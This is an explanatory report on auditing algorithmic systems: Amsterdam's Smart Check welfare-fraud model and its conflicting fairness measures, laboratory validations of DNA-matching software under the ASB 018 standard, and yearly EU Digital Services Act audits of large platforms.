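The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of algorithm whose predictions people can trace back to its inputs. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The inputs did not include gender, nationality or age. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information like this. But the developers knew that leaving the information out does not guarantee fairness, because other characteristics can correlate with it.

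Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled each case as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that these labels could be subjective. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

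### Outside reviews and objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025) describes the Commission as an external, independent committee that advises the city on sensitive uses of personal data. According to the city's dates, the live pilot had already begun when the Commission gave advice on the model in May 2023. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

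City staff first presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected to variables such as year of birth and to the lack of democratic control over algorithms that use citizens' data. It also argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and other variables but continued with the project.

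Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the model had unfixable problems. He acknowledged that the city had used every tool advocates of responsible AI recommend, but called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it, which was too late for them to weigh these opinions.

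### Four ways to count wrong flags

In May 2022 the developers tested the first version on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A "false positive" here is a flagged application that the investigators thought did not need investigation. Lighthouse Reports published the following results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

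| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often wrong. New York's impact ratio uses only the share of each group selected, so it would not reveal this disagreement.

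The city decided to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that this harm should fall equally on every group. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than its impact on vulnerable groups. By the city's measure, the model's first version was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

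The developers then ran the same test on the caseworkers and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Scrapping the model would therefore not leave applicants with an unbiased process.

### Why the measures conflict

The dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, led researchers to prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. In 2016 ProPublica correctly reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the software's developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating did reoffend.

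Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in any group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who have the property the model is looking for, such as reoffending.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the property. It equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.
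- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the model flags.

They always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags have the property it predicts, and it misses 30% of the people who have it. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have the property and the model flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of its flags, so it also flags 150 of the 500 people without the property, which is a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group the base rate is 0.25. The model flags 175 of the 250 people with the property and 75 of the 750 without it, which is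 a false positive rate of 0.10.

An innocent person in the first group is therefore three times as likely to be flagged, although the model has the same PPV and false negative rate in both groups. The developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting at least one of these differ. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so wherever COMPAS's high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups, there had to be some gap in error rates. Chouldechova still found a considerable gap at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

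Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. Their first condition is calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, 60% have the property being predicted. The other two are that people with the property receive the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on the method of scoring, so it also applies to human judges and caseworkers.

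The figures in the table imply that Amsterdam's staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating. Because of this difference, even if the model had wrongly flagged the same share of each group, which was the city's chosen measure of fairness, the false positive rates would have differed. If it wrongly flagged 16 of every 100 applicants in each group, that would be 40% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation (16 of 40) but 30% of the Dutch ones (16 of 53). A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would therefore still be more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

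The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorems also take the base rates as given, and errors in the labels can distort those rates. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, define reoffending as a future arrest, which depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest. If Amsterdam's staff were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 60% and 47% reflects their prejudice, and some of the flags they judged correct were wrong.

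### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias against people with non-Western nationalities, the developers changed how much each training case counted. As an invented example, suppose the training data contained 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. The developers could count each labelled Western case 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 0.83 times, so that both groups' labelled cases add up to about 50. They would swap these weights for the cases not worth investigating. In the weighted data, the same share of each group is labelled as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to learn to penalise characteristics that correlate with nationality.

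Reweighting corrects an error if the original difference came from caseworkers' prejudice. But if non-Western applicants really did make more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because the forms are in Dutch, it removes a real difference from the training data. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which of these happened.

The correction worked by the city's measure. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the team could continue "because it was fair". But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially, and the developers had not tried to correct the bias against men. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other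 people, and they fared even worse under the reweighted one. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. De Zwart had also warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of those in certain neighbourhoods.

### The pilot

The city used Smart Check on live applications between April and August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) cites the city's evaluation, in which the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%). Staff then used a checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed an investigator. The application form described the algorithm and let people opt out, but nobody did.

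Bias reappeared, this time against other groups. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The impossibility theorems cannot explain this reversal, because the measure stayed the same while the applicants and the circumstances changed.

Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people in the pilot. The developers had trained it on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. If that share were exactly half in the training data and 7% among real applicants, and the two populations were otherwise alike, a score at the cut-off of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application was worth investigating. Raising the cut-off could have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

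Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 of the 791 women and 90 of the 791 men, or 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large in about one pilot in eight. To detect a real gap of this size four times out of five, the city would have needed roughly 5,400 applicants. The true counts may differ, but a pilot of this size could not have reliably shown whether the model had a moderate bias, let alone how it treated small groups such as migrant women with children.

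The sources also disagree about whether the model worked. The journalists report that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The City of Amsterdam's project overview states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt, relying on the city's documents, also reports that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Part of the disagreement may come from whether one counts everyone the model flagged or only those staff sent to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

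The journalists at Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's numbers, because privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. They designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation. The city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

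### What a certificate could have stated

Before the pilot, an auditor could have accurately certified that, among people who applied between April 2021 and March 2022, the reweighted Smart Check model wrongly flagged about the same share of those with Western and non-Western nationalities, as judged by the city's own investigators. The certificate would have specified the measure, the groups compared, the population and the period. It would have remained true after the pilot, but it would not have shown whether the model was fair to a woman who applied in the summer of 2023.

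A more useful certificate would also include the margin of error and the caseworkers' results on the same measure. Testing more groups would help, though it requires sensitive data whose use European law restricts.

*Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the government's Dutch Algorithm Register, includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city based this claim on tests from before the pilot, which are now outdated. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use, but the claim remains in the present tense.

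### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have supplied roughly the number of applicants calculated above. But the team could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

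On a favourable reading, the testing worked, because the city measured the model on live cases, found that it could not vouch for the results and stopped using it after fewer than 1,600 applications. The childcare benefits scandal, by comparison, lasted six years. The tests also revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

However, the city had no clear rule for when to stop. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also a vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. No model could have met the alderman's standard, and the caseworkers who took over again had already failed to meet it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its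 own biases. If the city had set a tolerable gap and a minimum number of applicants in advance, the pilot's result could have counted for or against the model.

The Participation Council's objection supports a less favourable reading. The council told the city to stop in March 2022, two months before the developers found any bias in the first version. It argued that the city should not profile every applicant to find the 3% who commit fraud. No bias test could have answered that objection, because it did not depend on error rates. The city used the parts of the council's advice that could improve the model, and in its project overview it credits citizen participation with a "crucial role", but Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, recalls that "everyone was against it." Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes similar attitudes in a study of benefit recipients,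 whose opposition to AI in welfare decisions hardly weakened when researchers offered them a hypothetical right of appeal.

The order of events favours this second reading. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the council was "being informed" about a system officials had been developing for years. She also asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact welfare recipients in person. Officials could have put both questions to the council in 2019, before there was a model to test.

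The recipients' representatives were also critical of the old process. Asked about discrimination by caseworkers, van der Vliet said that her group had always pointed it out. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

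## Audits of DNA-matching software that met the standard

Crime laboratories in the US have a published standard for testing the software that links suspects to DNA, and a federal judge has treated compliance with it as a reason to admit the software's results in court. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared five laboratory reports with this standard. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, although none of the laboratories had used the errors it found to decide which kinds of DNA sample the software should not analyse.

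### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. Laboratories look at about 20 places on the DNA where people differ. A person normally has at most two variants at each place, and the equipment displays each variant as a peak whose height reflects the amount of DNA. In a mixture, the contributors' peaks overlap, some peaks are missing because there was too little DNA, and copying the DNA creates a few false ones. Probabilistic genotyping software tries many combinations of genetic profiles that could have produced the peaks and gives more weight to those that fit better. Many older methods treated all possible combinations as equally probable, according to SWGDAM's *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, draft guidance from a group of forensic scientists that advises the FBI.

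The software then reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(E | Hp) ÷ P(E | Hd)

*E* is the DNA result. *Hp* is the prosecution's hypothesis, for example that the suspect and two unknown people contributed to the sample. *Hd* is the alternative, for example that three unknown people did. The ratio is the probability of *E* under *Hp* divided by its probability under *Hd*.

Suppose the software finds a 60% probability that the person who left most of the DNA has the same variants as the suspect at one place, and 5% of the population has those variants. The ratio for that place is 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. Three independent places like this give 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728, so 20 places can give a ratio in the billions.

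Cybergenetics (2026), which makes the program TrueAllele, describes a case in which the ratio was 98,000 for the defendant and a seven-person DNA mixture on a plastic bag. The DNA result was therefore 98,000 times as probable if he had contributed as if he had not. This does not mean the odds that he had contributed were 98,000 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence had left 100 equally likely people, including him, the odds before the test would have been 1 to 99, and multiplying by 98,000 gives about 990 to 1. If it had left a million, the same ratio would have given only about a 9% chance that he had contributed.

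TrueAllele's main rival is STRmix, whose developers announced in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

### The standard and the five reports

A laboratory must test the software with its own equipment and samples before using it in criminal cases. Forensic scientists call this "internal validation", and the developer does a separate "developmental validation". Jin and colleagues treat internal validations as audits. Internal validations are not third-party audits, because the laboratory is checking a product it wants to use. One of their main purposes is to establish the range of samples on which the software performs acceptably.

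The standard for these tests is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), usually called ASB 018. The board belongs to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. Laboratories must "address" four properties:

- Sensitivity is the software's ability to give ratios above 1 to people who contributed.
- Specificity is its ability to give ratios below 1 to people who did not.
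- Precision is how closely the ratios agree when the laboratory repeats the same analysis.
- Accuracy is agreement with a calculation by hand or by another program.

The laboratory decides how many samples are "sufficient", which settings to test and what error rate it will accept, if it names one. Its own DNA technical leader approves the documents that show conformance. SWGDAM's older guidelines, which many laboratories also follow, are even looser. Under the 2015 version, a laboratory may decide that a study is not necessary.

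Jin and colleagues found only five reports in the public repository run by the association of US crime laboratory directors, although they estimate that around 100 exist. All five concern STRmix. Two come from New York City's medical examiner (2016 and 2021), and the others from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2018), the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024). The researchers took every sentence in the standard that used "shall" about internal validation and turned most of them into questions. Where the wording was ambiguous, they generally chose the most lenient reading. They then searched each report for passages that could satisfy the requirements, and found one for every requirement that applied.

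| Requirement | What was enough on the lenient reading | What a laboratory could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Address sensitivity and specificity | Any results for known contributors and non-contributors | Which error rates are acceptable |
| Perform "sufficient" studies of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variability | Whether there were enough samples to support the conclusion |
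| Include samples that represent the laboratory's casework | Wording that suggests the samples are representative | Which samples the laboratory intends to analyse |
| Include compromised DNA | Any degraded, inhibited or very small sample | Error rates for degraded mixtures |
| Consider wrong estimates of the number of contributors | An experiment that changes the number | How often analysts' mistakes lead to wrong ratios |

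This method shows what the standard's wording permits, but not that an inspector would have approved all five reports. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate the standard. The researchers had to infer the standard's goals from its text and an official factsheet because the board had not set them out. The paper discloses that two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of software.

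They nevertheless found concrete weaknesses. In Maryland's tests the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected" without stating beforehand what it expected. The laboratory tested 17 five-person mixtures, while New York tested 40 in 2021. Even if none of Maryland's 17 had produced an error, the true error rate could have been as high as about one mixture in six, at the 95% confidence level. Every laboratory measured accuracy only on samples from one person, which are the easiest, although the standard also considers simple two-person mixtures suitable. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, the New Zealand institute that developed STRmix, submitted the summary and data files, so it may have done much of the testing.

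No laboratory described an error as unacceptable. The New York laboratory wrote in 2016 that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". Some laboratories decided to report weak results, such as likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This removes many small errors but not the most dangerous ones, because a suspect who shares many variants with a true contributor, such as the contributor's brother, can receive a ratio far above 1,000 without having touched the object.

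### An untested step: counting the contributors

Before STRmix can analyse a mixture, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to it. Nine variants at one place in the DNA imply at least five people, since each person has at most two. But five people who share variants may show no more than eight at any place, so the mixture can look like it came from four. In a federal court ruling, Judge Orrick described a laboratory that had underestimated the number of contributors to all of its five-person test mixtures for this reason. The ruling also cites a 2018 study in which analysts underestimated the number for 64% of five-person mixtures.

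ASB 018 requires the laboratory to address sensitivity and specificity, and to "consider" the effect of estimating too many or too few contributors. Maryland met the first requirement by measuring error rates with the true number of contributors, which it knew because it had made the mixtures itself. It met the second with a separate experiment, in which it changed the number and observed whether the ratios rose or fell.

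In a criminal case, nobody knows for certain how many people's DNA is in the sample. The analyst estimates the number, sometimes wrongly, and the software uses that estimate to calculate a ratio. Maryland did not measure an error rate for this whole process, so its figures of 1.3% and 16% show how the software performs with better information than an analyst will have.

In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of contributors to 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then wrongly excluded several contributors. Such errors can harm an innocent defendant, because the person excluded could be the one who committed the crime. The laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice some wrong results because they looked "unintuitive", and would run the software again, but it did not test whether analysts do notice. It could have given them unlabelled mixtures,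 let them follow the normal procedure to the end and counted the wrong ratios that remained.

### What compliance shows about one defendant

A validation that meets the standard supports a conclusion about the tests a laboratory has done. A jury needs to know whether the likelihood ratio for one sample is reliable. That also depends on how many people contributed DNA to the sample, how much each left, whether they were related and what the analyst assumed.

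In *United States v. Ortiz*, decided in 2024, prosecutors wanted to use a STRmix result from a gun. The defence argued that the sample probably contained DNA from at least six people and that nobody had properly validated STRmix for so many. The judge excluded the evidence. In 2025 another federal judge excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page by NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that supported the defendant on appeal, attributes the decision partly to gaps in the laboratory's capability and partly to the government's failure to give it the necessary facts.

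Jin and colleagues report that in both cases the sample fell outside the limits the laboratory had established in its own validation, so the defence could point to a specific limit. If a laboratory never sets limits, defendants can't make this argument, and the laboratory's evidence is harder to exclude.

Compliance with a standard can count against a defendant. Federal judges assess whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury, and one factor is whether standards control the method. In *United States v. Anderson*, Judge Brann found in 2023 that TrueAllele complied with the relevant standards, including ASB 018, and weighed this in favour of admitting the result. An appeals court affirmed the decision in March 2026 in an opinion by Judge Bove (*United States v. Anderson*, 2026). The defendant had asked for TrueAllele's source code to test it, but the court held that existing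 independent tests were sufficient, according to the National Law Review. Compliance has less legal force here than under the EU AI Act, where meeting certain standards creates a legal presumption, because an American judge only weighs it alongside other evidence. However, the judge may still give weight to a laboratory's compliance without examining how little the standard required.

Developers can also claim compliance in very general terms. Cybergenetics' *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems TrueAllele Casework System* (2023) answers five of the requirements with the sentence "These studies have been conducted" and a reference to a table of studies. The company says its account of compliance applies to all TrueAllele laboratories, although internal validation is meant to test what happens in each one.

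A defendant therefore needs the laboratory's full validation report, its results for samples like the disputed one, and the analyst's reasons for choosing the number of contributors. Few laboratories publish their reports, and the five that Jin and colleagues read often omitted the details an outside expert would need. New York's 2016 report, for example, plotted the ratios for non-contributors but did not give their exact values.

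### How laboratories and developers defend their methods

Laboratories argue that they need room for judgement. The laboratory protocol *Analysis Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (January 2026) states that not every situation "can or should be covered by a pre-set rule". SWGDAM writes that validation cannot account for every scenario, though it wants laboratories to try to cover the variation they expect. This is a good reason not to impose identical tests on every laboratory, but it is not a reason why a laboratory can't choose its own acceptable error rate and write it down before testing.

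The software may also be better than the method it replaced. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a federal appeals court reversed a decision to exclude a STRmix result. The opinion, by Sutton (2021), quotes a description of the software as a "major improvement over purely subjective interpretation". The quality of the earlier method matters here, as the caseworkers' own bias did in Amsterdam. However, better performance on average does not show that a particular sample is within the software's limits.

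Cybergenetics cites more than 40 validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed, and has tested mixtures with up to ten unknown contributors. The company's *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times after a challenge and that higher courts have upheld it in all nine appeals. The studies are evidence that the software can work under many conditions. The rulings add less evidence, because judges rely partly on those same studies and on compliance with standards.

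In one federal drug case, the two leading programs gave very different likelihood ratios for the same mixture. TrueAllele's were about a millionth, which is strong evidence that the suspect did not contribute, while STRmix's were near one tenth. Cybergenetics, which develops TrueAllele, maintains that both were right because STRmix used only about 10% of the data. But a laboratory that treats everything between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive would have reported only the TrueAllele result as favouring the suspect. A court could not decide which ratio to use by checking compliance with ASB 018.

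### Whether a tighter standard would help

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum tests and the intermediate steps on which other requirements depend. They also want defence lawyers to help write the standards. A stricter ASB 018 could require laboratories to state which samples they intend to analyse, set acceptable error rates in advance and measure errors using their own analysts' estimates of the number of contributors. The error rates would then include mistakes in those estimates, which would fix the omission in the Maryland example.

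Other gaps would remain in a different form. If laboratories set their own limits, Maryland could have allowed a false negative rate of 20% and passed with 16%. But a defence lawyer could then challenge the 20% limit, which is impossible when no limit is set. More detailed rules could also favour one product. Perlin (2025), in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation*, complains that SWGDAM's draft centres on problems with validating STRmix and ignores other approaches. Perlin has a commercial interest as Cybergenetics' chief scientist, but a rule written around one program's settings may be a poor test of another program.

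No standard for laboratories would have fully solved the problem in the comforter case, where the laboratory lacked facts that the government should have supplied. For unusual samples like this, a laboratory could make mixtures with similar features and report how often the software gets them wrong. This would cost more than relying on a general validation, but it would address the question the jury has to answer.

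The AAFS Standards Board is revising ASB 018. OSAC (2025), a body that maintains a registry of forensic standards, reported that the new edition will also cover how laboratories develop and verify their protocols for casework. The tests could then cover analysts' decisions, depending on what "verify" requires. The draft was not on NIST's list of standards open for comment in late November 2026.

The revision may have little effect on older validations. While the first edition was being drafted, a commenter told the AAFS Standards Board that exempting software laboratories had already validated would be unfair to defendants. The board advised laboratories to review their earlier work but did not require them to repeat it. Jin and colleagues found no updated versions of the three reports that predate the standard. Unless the next edition also applies to existing validations, laboratories can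 keep presenting evidence based on tests they designed before it was published.

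## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. These requirements apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Amazon. The DSA seldom specifies how much risk is too much, just as the forensic standard ASB 018 lets each laboratory decide how many errors to accept. Unlike ASB 018, the DSA also requires each company to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

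### From risk assessment to audit report

Under Article 34 of the Act, a company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) lists four kinds: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to health and well-being, including gender-based violence. The company must consider how its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, affect these risks. It must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.

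Article 37 requires an auditor to check compliance with these two duties and dozens of others, such as handling complaints and labelling advertisements. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers have tested the effects of this arrangement experimentally in audits of factory pollution. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) supplements the Act with detailed rules. The auditor must not have advised the company on the matters under audit. The company must give the auditor access to its data, staff, algorithms and test environments, and must not influence the choice of methods.

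For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions, with reasonable assurance. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor suggests improvements, for example to its internal controls. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

If the opinion is less than positive, the auditor makes recommendations. The company then has one month to write an "audit implementation report" on how it will follow them, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If it refuses a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It has a further three months to publish the reports, according to EU Reporter. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, may consider the audit but makes its own decisions, and can fine a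 company up to 6% of its global turnover.

### What auditors must do with algorithms

The Delegated Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding by themselves, state that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests. An auditor might independently reproduce the company's accuracy figures, run the system in a simulated environment, collect data from the live service or try to make the system fail. Where a system personalises what people see, the auditor's samples should cover the different user groups that result.

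The binding articles are weaker. Holznagel explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors must analyse information about algorithmic systems but have to test the systems only if they still have "reasonable doubts" afterwards. He points out that this is a minimum and that auditors may test without such doubts. He also thinks auditors should have had doubts about recommender systems from the start, given what researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already reported.

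### The first three rounds

The first audits covered 19 services, and the companies published the reports at the end of 2024. Albert notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19. The second round of reports appeared in late 2025, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in 23 of them. Temu and XNXX were also required to publish reports but had not done so by December 2025. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the audits work.

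| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly all companies receive a negative overall opinion because they have so many duties. If an auditor reaches 75 conclusions and each has a 6% chance of being negative, only about one report in 100 will contain no negative conclusion. In 2025, only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion, and only Snapchat received a positive one with comments. KPMG inferred both opinions because the reports did not state them. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

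KPMG describes the decline in negative conclusions as a steady improvement, but its percentages for individual duties add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. This can make compliance appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose auditors examine 100 duties and find 11 breaches. If they withhold a conclusion on five of those 11 the next year, the share of negative conclusions falls from 11% to 6% (6 of 95), although no company has changed anything. Some of the improvement is probably real, since negative conclusions also became rarer where auditors seldom withheld a conclusion. For the duty to publish reports on content moderation, for example, they fell from 31% to 22%. The second round also included four services not audited before, which makes the two years harder to compare.

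The results for single duties in 2025 are more informative than the totals. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors (28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Explain how recommender systems work (27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
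| Tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content (16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most critical about the duty to send people who report illegal content a timely decision that explains how to contest it. Compliance with this duty is easy to check. There is no such simple test of whether a company has properly assessed the risk to elections, and on this question auditors preferred to add comments. According to Albert, these comments were mostly vague requests for clearer policies and better documentation in the first round.

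The third round was due in late November 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some reports were still missing on 1 December, so nobody can yet count the round's audit opinions in the same way. They found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025.

### Companies that define their own duties

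Many of the Act's terms need interpretation. For example, an auditor cannot judge whether Facebook handles complaints in a "timely" manner until someone decides how long that is. Holznagel expected the auditors to define such terms, but EY's report on Facebook used the wording of the law as its audit criteria and added "Management's definition" where Facebook's owner, Meta, had supplied one. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

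Meta defines a timely decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta starts suspending users at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour geographical block, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

This is partly due to the Delegated Regulation, under which the audit criteria should be based on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets its benchmark but the auditor has remarks about the benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who thought seven violations were far too many might therefore still have to conclude that Meta complied. Holznagel reads the rule more narrowly. In his view, auditors may use a company's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because Article 37 requires them to assess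 compliance with the Act. Otherwise a company could satisfy almost any duty by defining it loosely enough. His reading makes more sense of the Act, but the recital on comments also gives some support to the auditors' approach.

Auditors who rely on borrowed criteria can miss a problem completely. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember when users chose this feed, so users had to choose it repeatedly. EY did not mention the issue. Holznagel's explanation is that EY never worked out what a real choice would require. A similar difficulty arises when US state laws have auditors check AI developers against the developers' own safety frameworks.

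Publishing the definitions still improved transparency. Outsiders did not know about the threshold of seven violations before the audits, and now they can object to it.

### Checking procedure more than substance

A video platform might rate as "low" the risk that its feed will show teenagers long runs of videos about extreme dieting. An auditor could confirm that the platform has a written method for rating risks, that staff followed it and that a manager approved the result, but these checks would not reveal that the rating is wrong. The auditor could test the rating itself by setting up accounts for fictional teenagers and counting the dieting videos they are shown.

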